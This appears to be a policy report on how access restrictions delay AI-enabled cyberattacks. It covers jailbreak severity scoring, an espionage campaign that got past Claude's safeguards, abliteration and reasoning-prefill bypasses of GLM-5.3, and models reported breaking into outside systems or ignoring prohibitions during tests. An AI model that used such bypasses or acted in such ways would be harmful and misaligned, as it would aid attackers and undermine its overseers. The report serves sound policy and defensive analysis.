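The government was reasonably concerned that the bypass could do more than the demonstration showed, and that the same method might have unlocked something worse on a harder target. Officials could not rule that out in the first few days, so there was an argument for pausing Fable 5 while experts checked. But this concern was a weak reason to suspend Mythos 5, because the partners who used that model already had fewer safeguards, and bypassing Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they did not already have.

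### Scoring a bypass against what is already public

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging such findings, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating comes from adding up scores on four measures.

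| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

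Scoring starts with the capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the whole finding rates 0, however easy or widely known the bypass is. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* counts the gain as zero if a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent software around it and no extra expert help.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before then would have rated highly, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two more of the company's examples. Anthropic gives a 4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds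 of attack, and a 0 to a common tutorial example of attacking a database.

This baseline makes the scale useful for estimating delay. If an attacker already has an adequate substitute, the safeguard was not delaying that task, and defenders lose nothing when it is bypassed. The baseline also means a bypass can become less severe without anyone fixing it, because other public models have improved.

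Based on Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon finding would probably rate 0. A directive over that finding had led Anthropic to suspend two of its own models weeks before it published the draft, so it had an interest in a rule that gave this rating. The rule is still sensible, but an outside body should decide what counts as equivalent. A few easy examples can't show that a bypass offers nothing new, because the tester may not have tried hard ones.

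The scale also fits determined attackers less well than it fits the general public. If a state spent months developing a secret bypass that only experts could operate, the bypass would score low for discoverability and ease, even though the state has the time and experts to use it. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise a rating above the calculated level, but not to lower it, and they would need to raise it in a case like this.

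CNAS proposes a similar assessment that also measures what it calls depth, which is whether a bypass works only for a single question or throughout a long task that an agent carries out by itself. Depth matters a great deal here because one forbidden answer is rarely enough to develop an exploit.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In real attacks, the attackers go on to use the bypasses they find. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

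Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

The refusals evidently did not delay this group long enough to prevent the break-ins. Monitoring worked better, since it ended the group's use of those accounts, gave victims a warning they might not otherwise have had, and may have saved some of the remaining targets. But the attackers kept whatever data they had already taken, and they could rebuild their system around another company's model or a downloaded one.

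Claude's mistakes were another obstacle. The attackers had to check its results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not exist or presented public information as secret. This obstacle has probably shrunk as models have become more reliable. The campaign relied largely on existing hacking tools, so it is better evidence about agents running attacks than about models writing new exploits.

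### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but in 2026 there were reports that people outside the group had gained access. Access gating no longer delays anyone who gets in this way, even if everyone else still has to wait. The harm depends on who they are, what they do with the model and how soon the developer notices.

Such leaks become more likely as a programme grows. If each member organisation independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, a programme with 50 organisations, roughly the number in Project Glasswing at its launch, would have about a 39% chance of at least one leak in a year. With 200, roughly the number after its June expansion, the chance would be about 87%. The 1% is an assumption, and better account security would lower the risk, but a developer that wants to reach many defenders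 should plan for some leaks.

The developer can at least shut off a leaked login once it discovers the problem, and its records may show what the intruder asked for.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed by The Jerusalem Post that month, argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

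If Segal is right, keeping the attackers away from the strongest models would have delayed this theft little or not at all. They spent their time getting into the company, where an AI tool was already available. An AI developer's identity checks do little in such a case because the customer is genuine. Binance was better placed than any developer to limit what the tool could access and to require human approval for dangerous actions.

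## How soon do freely downloadable models catch up?

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, and run or change them on a private machine. Once such a model can adequately replace a closed one, restricting access to the closed model no longer delays attackers. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

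A developer that releases a model for download can no longer monitor how people use it, screen their requests, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this loss is permanent. Deleting the original download would achieve little because other people can keep sharing their copies.

Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training. One common method, abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested several ways around the refusals of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time.

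Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, breaks these figures down. GLM-5.3 refused a directly malicious request, but it complied 64% of the time when the testers described the work as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the start of its reasoning for it. An abliterated version, modified to suppress refusals, complied in every case and kept broadly the same general scientific ability. Several developers published modified versions within days of the launch, so an attacker doesn't need to know how to make one.

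Users can get help with some exploit work without such a trick. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, the previous model in the series, with 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose.

Z.ai tried to slow the spread of GLM-5.3's abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also said it would reserve sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Z.ai can enforce that restriction only on its own service, because it doesn't control copies of the model that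 run on other people's computers.

### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, testers give an open-weight model and a series of closed models the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that did about as well and count the months between the two releases. An open model released in June that matches a closed model released in February lags by four months.

This method relies on past data, so it doesn't show that open models will match April's best closed model by August. Some advances may be harder to reproduce than others, and AISI gives the same warning about the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

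CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine results from several benchmarks. The method estimates task difficulty and model ability together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 9) would have a chance of about 53% (odds of 10 to 9) if it scored 400 points higher.

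The lag between closed and open models doesn't include the work of getting an open model running. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of the most powerful AI chips available. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would also take an enormous amount of computing power. An attacker can rent the hardware, but still has to install the model, connect it to hacking tools and find out which tasks it can do. That might take an organised group days and put off a beginner altogether.

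Published estimates of how far open models lag also exclude closed models that developers have not announced. Counting those models would lengthen the estimated lag, but this would matter little to an attacker, who cannot use an unannounced model without stealing it or breaking into the developer's systems.

The safeguards on closed models matter more. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their separate safeguard systems switched off, but members of the public can only use the models with those systems on. With its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 5% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits. An open model that is months behind in ability can therefore still be more useful for attacks than anything else an unverified user can get.

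### Four to seven months behind in July

AISI's July study is the most detailed public measurement. It used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking ciphers. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed about one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

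GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The open models were further behind on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models of its time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months on this exercise. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

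In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The lag later shortened to 4 to 7 months, even though closed models were improving quickly. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. But on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, and one of the largest improvements AISI had seen came during those ten weeks.

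Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 in July and has since released its weights, as TechInformed reports. British and American government testers examined it before that release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| V8 flaws exploited to run arbitrary code, of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
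| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder, which gives the exact scores. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits.

K3 was evidently better at moving through a network than at writing exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 during long attacks but had no confirmed successes on FrontierCyber, a harder set of vulnerability research tasks. K3 might have been an adequate substitute for a closed model for an attacker who already had a stolen password, but probably not for one who needed a new browser exploit.

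### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview at exploit writing?

By September, GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Mythos Preview on some exploit-writing tests. When Anthropic ran both on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. On an internal Anthropic benchmark that requires taking full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% on the same benchmark.

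Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 12 months to build similar models, so the open model arrived sooner than expected, at least for this skill.

Anthropic sells closed models and wants governments to test successors to GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that the model is dangerous. But CAISI reached a broadly similar view in its own assessment. According to Kumari, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and judged it to be about four months behind the American frontier.

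Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on more realistic work. In one session, it found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The model took a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention.

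Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in a six-hour test, while Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3's total is also below the 157 that Wang and colleagues recorded for Mythos Preview in May, although the two tests may have used different time limits.

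GLM-5.3 was weaker still at long attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment.

Memorized code may have raised some of GLM-5.3's scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A model that has memorized the original code can find the change without working out why it is dangerous. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model kept reproducing such code after Irregular had forbidden it.

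Closed models also memorize code, so memorization affects the comparison between models less than it affects each model's score. It can't explain the browser exploit, because those flaws were previously unknown. GLM-5.3 can therefore do some of the exploit work that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April, but no open model in these tests has matched Mythos 5.

### Why the estimates differ

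By October, published estimates of GLM-5.3's lag ranged from about four to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same figure for the best open model in late October. An earlier 2026 study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put open models about 5.7 months behind.

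| Source of estimate | Open model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Leading open models | 291 tasks | About 5.7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

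CAISI and Epoch AI used different sets of benchmarks, and the timing of Mythos Preview may have widened the disagreement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release, whereas six or seven months before the release was the beginning of the year, before that jump in capability.

A small difference in benchmark scores can change the estimated lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scored 100 in February and the next one scored 130 in April. An open model that scored 131 in August would be four months behind. If it scored 129, it would still be closest to the April model, but the most recent closed model it had beaten would be the one from February, six months earlier. Benchmark scores are not precise to two points. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench differed by about three points within July.

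The lag also depends on the skill. Open models seem to lag least on short tasks and more on long attacks, where one unsolved step can end the attempt. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months in general ability, less than its later estimate for cybersecurity. The lag on the particular task an attacker cares about may be far from the average.

Testers also have to decide how long a model may work. Lyptus Research measured tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimated the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that length was 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens gave the same improvement as about ten months of progress, which is longer than any of the lags in the table.

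### Cheaper models and repeated attempts

The effect of the token limit matters because many open models are cheap to run. A comparison at equal token limits gives both models the same amount of work, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At advertised prices, AISI found these costs:

| Older closed model | Newer open model | 100-million-token network attack | Average for short tasks both always solved |
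|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | $85 against $46 | $15.17 against $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 against $1.19 | $12.50 against $0.28 |

For the price of one network attack with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success (an illustrative figure), at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. Extra attempts don't help with a step the model cannot do at all.

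Repeated attempts help more with writing exploits than with breaking into a network. An attacker can run a vulnerable copy of a program on a private machine and crash it a thousand times without anyone noticing. On a victim's network, repeated failures could set off alarms.

The company Vals tested how well AI models could attack simulated networks, in a study that WIRED reported in November. In one scenario, the network was accessible through a public website. In a harder one, the model had to break into one company's network to reach another's. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access, which OpenAI gives only to approved users, completed about 81% of the objectives, while a DeepSeek model completed 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with Sol.

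In the harder scenario, Sol completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21. The overall percentages are averages of the two scenarios, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If both scenarios counted equally, DeepSeek would have scored about 78% on the easier one and Sol 75%, so the restricted model's overall advantage came from the harder one.

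Nikhil Ravi, a researcher at Vals, said open models were beginning to catch up with the best models available only through trusted-access programmes. The claim holds for Sol, but OpenAI keeps its strongest exploit-writing abilities in GPT-6 Cyber. Vals also scored models by the objectives they met, so a model could score well without completing the attack.

Open models did even better in a test by the Israeli company A Security, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company planted flaws in newly written web applications and ran each model in the same system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs.

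DeepSeek, an open model, cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM-5.3, also open, cost $10.49, so open models are not always cheaper. These figures exclude parts of a full scan, such as the initial search for leads. The models started with the same 100 leads, so the test also skipped some work that a stronger model might have done better.

Most of these prices are for hosted services, where the host can see the requests and close the account. An attacker who wants privacy has to own or rent the hardware. Assuming a model needs eight high-end chips at $4 each per hour, an eight-hour job would cost $256, which suggests that privacy need not be expensive.

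### Learning from a closed model's answers

Open-weight developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The developer sends a closed model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. This can be much cheaper than working out how to get good answers from scratch. It requires only an account with the closed model's developer, so distillation can begin the day a new public model comes out.

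Filters limit what the new model can learn through distillation, because if a classifier blocks requests for exploits, the collected replies will contain refusals instead. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor exploit writing. If so, K3 learned general skills from a closed model, but the filters had blocked the answers that would have taught it to take over a program.

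K3's results fit this explanation. On average, it got more than halfway through the network attack, which depends largely on planning and general computer skills, but it could not turn any of the 41 V8 flaws into arbitrary code execution. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot did little training on exploits and the hardest step was too difficult for K3. The test scores alone aren't enough to determine which is correct.

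GLM-5.3 shows that filters on closed models only briefly kept open models from writing exploits. Its developer launched it less than a month after the joint assessment of K3. Open-weight developers can also train directly on exploit tasks without a closed model's answers, because a computer can check whether an exploit worked.

If the hypothesis about K3 is right, refusals and classifiers delay rival developers as well as individual attackers. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so anyone trying to collect Fable 5's answers about exploits would get Opus 4.8's instead. A verified account with fewer blocks would be much more useful for distillation, which gives developers another reason to watch for verified users who send unusually large numbers of requests.

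### Can a better harness replace a better model?

An attacker can also make an open model more capable after release by improving the harness around it, so a lag measured with a simple harness may overstate the delay for a skilled group.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an experiment by Michael Riegler and colleagues with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. They also included safe uses of risky functions to mislead tools that only look for suspicious words.

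In the full system, several copies of the model with different roles first examined the source code, with help from software that searched for known dangerous patterns. The system then ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared by hand and on variations the model wrote. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detected any memory errors these inputs caused. The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

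The researchers then removed the pattern search, the prepared inputs and a step that corrected the model's labels. The same model could no longer trigger any of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them and correctly named the type of only one. Some of its test inputs were placeholder text.

| Setup | Flaws found, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 |
| Model without the hand-built parts, confirmed by a crash | 0 |
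| Model without the hand-built parts, correct line of code | 2 |

The result shows that a benchmark score can depend heavily on the software around a model. It does not show that a good harness turns a tiny model into a capable hacker, because the system relied almost entirely on conventional tools. Pattern searches and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system also found the one flaw credited to the model. The researchers had also improved the system over five versions against the same nine flaws, so it might do much worse on an unfamiliar program. They did not test exploit writing or larger models.

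Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive ability depends on the model, the harness and the test method together, and that restricting access to models is necessary but not sufficient. Restrictions still delay particular exploits against particular products, but they cause less delay for the broad class of abilities that policymakers discuss. Riegler and colleagues want whoever builds a harness and relies on its test results to be responsible for assessing what the whole system can do.

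The experiment also supports restricting strong models. The harness took months of work and expert knowledge of software flaws to build, and without it the small model could not confirm any flaws. A typical attacker with neither a strong model nor that expertise would get nothing. The researchers accept this for typical attackers, but not for states and organised criminals, and add that others can reuse a published harness.

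They also concede that a developer can't know before release how much more capable a better harness will make its model. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, especially with open weights, which the developer cannot take back if someone later finds a more dangerous way to use them.

A harness can achieve more with a stronger open model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes AgentFlow, a system that automatically tries changes to a harness and keeps those that work. On one set of 89 computer tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten zero-days in a widely used browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that allowed sandbox escape.

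Skilled people have had similar success with open models outside the laboratory. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in live networks, including those of banks, airlines and government agencies. The win is stronger evidence about organised groups than about beginners, because Tenzai's staff supplied expertise that a beginner would lack.

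AgentFlow's search used 192 AI chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $97,000. A beginner could not afford this, but a state or a successful criminal group could. Anyone who later obtained the finished harness could use it without paying for the search.

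## Does competition between developers shorten the delay?

The main reason to expect competition to shorten the delay is that once several models can write the same exploit, an attacker needs only the least guarded one. That model's safeguards then determine the delay, so a strict developer cannot lengthen it alone.

Suppose three companies' models can all do a task, and their safeguards would delay a particular attacker by six months, two months and one day respectively. If the attacker can try all three, the delay is one day, and it would still be one day if the strictest company doubled its delay to a year. Each new developer adds another chance of a weak safeguard. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their safeguards effective, the chance that all five would succeed is about 59%. With ten developers, it would be about 35%. All these numbers are illustrative.

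There is some evidence that attackers compare models when choosing which to use. Members of cybercrime forums told each other that DeepSeek had lighter safeguards. Some closed American models also have weak safeguards. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal bypasses in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The argument applies only to models that are good enough for the task. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably escape the sandbox of Chrome's V8 engine in the ExploitBench tests. For an attacker who needed a model to do that, Anthropic's restriction determined the delay, no matter how weak its rivals' safeguards were. The argument also assumes that attackers will switch to another model. When police seized the addresses of attack-for-hire sites, many customers did not follow the sites to new ones. A beginner may likewise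 give up where a professional would quickly compare several models.

### Reasons to loosen and reasons to copy

A developer that restricts a model loses sales immediately, while everyone shares the benefit of the delay. If a rival then sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the benefit disappears but the developer keeps losing sales. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly reflect this problem, since a type of vulnerability leaves the high-risk category once a competitor's public model can find it. This is sensible because blocking help that is available elsewhere mostly hurts honest users, but it also means one careless release by a competitor can loosen Fable 5's restrictions.

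In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. His main example is hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and it concerns safety practices in general rather than limits on exploit writing.

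One practice that spread quickly was giving independent evaluators access. When Amodei promised in September to give them the kind of access employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both companies for letting evaluators in but finds that neither has given them everything it promised.

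Liability is another reason to copy a careful rival. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Courts often compare a defendant's precautions with those of similar firms. If most developers vet users of their exploit-writing models, a developer that doesn't may find its conduct harder to defend. thezvi calls liability vital but insufficient, because the incentives are misaligned. One difficulty is that the victim of an attack may never learn which model wrote the exploit.

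Public incidents have had a more visible effect. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an attack the company had not noticed for a week. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the news.

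In these incidents, the models attacked outside systems during the developers' own tests, and no criminal customer was involved. The obvious remedies are isolated test networks and closer monitoring, which do little to stop a customer who asks for an exploit. But an incident that frightens the public and Congress gives developers a reason to tighten safeguards on customer use as well as on testing.

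### The 2026 releases in order

The table compares each step with Anthropic's decision of April 7 to give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

| Date | Event | Days after April 7 | Did it match Mythos Preview's ability? | Did it match the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 30 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 23 at most | Partly | No, filters instead of vetting |
| By the end of May | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users | 54 at most | Partly | Yes |
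| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 63 | Yes | No, filters instead of vetting |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it is delaying GPT-6 Astra | 122 | Exceeded it | Yes, no public access |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 143 | On some exploit work | No |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 149 | Exceeded it | Partly, with vetting for advanced cyber work |

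GPT-5.5 came out within about three weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, but it was not a full substitute. In the ExploitGym tests, it exploited about three quarters as many vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview, and fewer than half as many with the standard defences switched on. An attacker could therefore have used GPT-5.5 instead against a fairly easy target, but often not against a well-defended one.

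GPT-5.5's safeguards probably added little delay for an expert, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass within hours. They protected better against people who would give up after a refusal.

OpenAI criticized Anthropic in April for choosing the defenders centrally, not for restricting access. OpenAI had been vetting users since February, two months before Project Glasswing, and it restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber in April and GPT-5.5-Cyber soon afterwards. The two companies disagreed about how many people should pass the vetting and who should set the criteria, but neither proposed giving the least restricted models to everyone.

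Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June was a larger change. The public had gone nine weeks without access to a model of this class. After the release, anyone could use one, but with filters that also block many harmless security requests.

Competition may have influenced when Anthropic released Mythos, though the company did not rush. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If so, attackers among the general public waited about four months longer for an Anthropic model of this class, although GPT-5.5 could do some of the same work during the last part of that period.

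### OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights. It also began to monitor every task Astra performed as an agent, so that it could interrupt dangerous activity.

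Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's delay of Astra may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview, but OpenAI also slowed Astra's development. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI voluntarily told the Trump administration about the delay.

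OpenAI reported on September 1 that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the benchmark's vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a new test from 20 V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In a separate test by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a well-defended browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

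OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing the delay. The August decision therefore postponed the release by at most 27 days, and probably by less, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time for testing anyway. The two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in had also stopped some of Astra's training, which may have delayed the release further. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions until August 28.

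The public received Astra with its normal safeguards, but only a small group of testers received access for advanced cyber work. This limit probably matters more to an unverified attacker than the 27 days, because it has no fixed end and the normal safeguards stop nearly all requests for proof-of-concept exploits.

OpenAI kept competing for security customers during the delay. Within days of announcing it, the company offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated one level below Critical. By vetting customers, OpenAI could keep earning money from cyber work while it held back its strongest model.

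### Z.ai holds back its weights for two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a week after OpenAI announced Astra's delay, then withheld the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai's business includes giving its models away, and the wait was a small step towards the practice of closed developers. It was also a change from June, when Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

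The wait for the model probably delayed attackers more than the strengthened safeguards did, because people could soon download versions modified to suppress the refusals. Someone who wanted to run the model privately therefore waited about two weeks, plus the time to get it working, and could then use it on each new patch without waiting again.

GLM-5.3's weights became public about six days before Astra did. OpenAI's caution could still delay the harder exploit work that only Astra could do, but not the work that GLM-5.3 could do.

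### The White House framework

A common rule for all developers would weaken the incentive to undercut a careful rival. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary government testing of models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the government uses classified benchmarks to identify "covered frontier models", and that developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before its wider release. The order broadly adopts the kind of staged access that Anthropic began with Project Glasswing.

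White House staff showed the resulting framework to companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it may not be read as restricting open models after release. During a review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

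Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, for the Daily Signal, that officials told industry representatives at the meeting they might add open-weight models to the framework later. In September, companies were still unsure which closed models it covered. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers they would know a new frontier model when they made one (*Scoop*, 2026).

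The framework also does not let the government delay or block a release, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. A developer that skips the review could therefore reach customers up to a month before a rival that takes part. But the government had already shown in June that it could use export controls against Fable 5, so a company may have good reason to cooperate even when the law does not require it.

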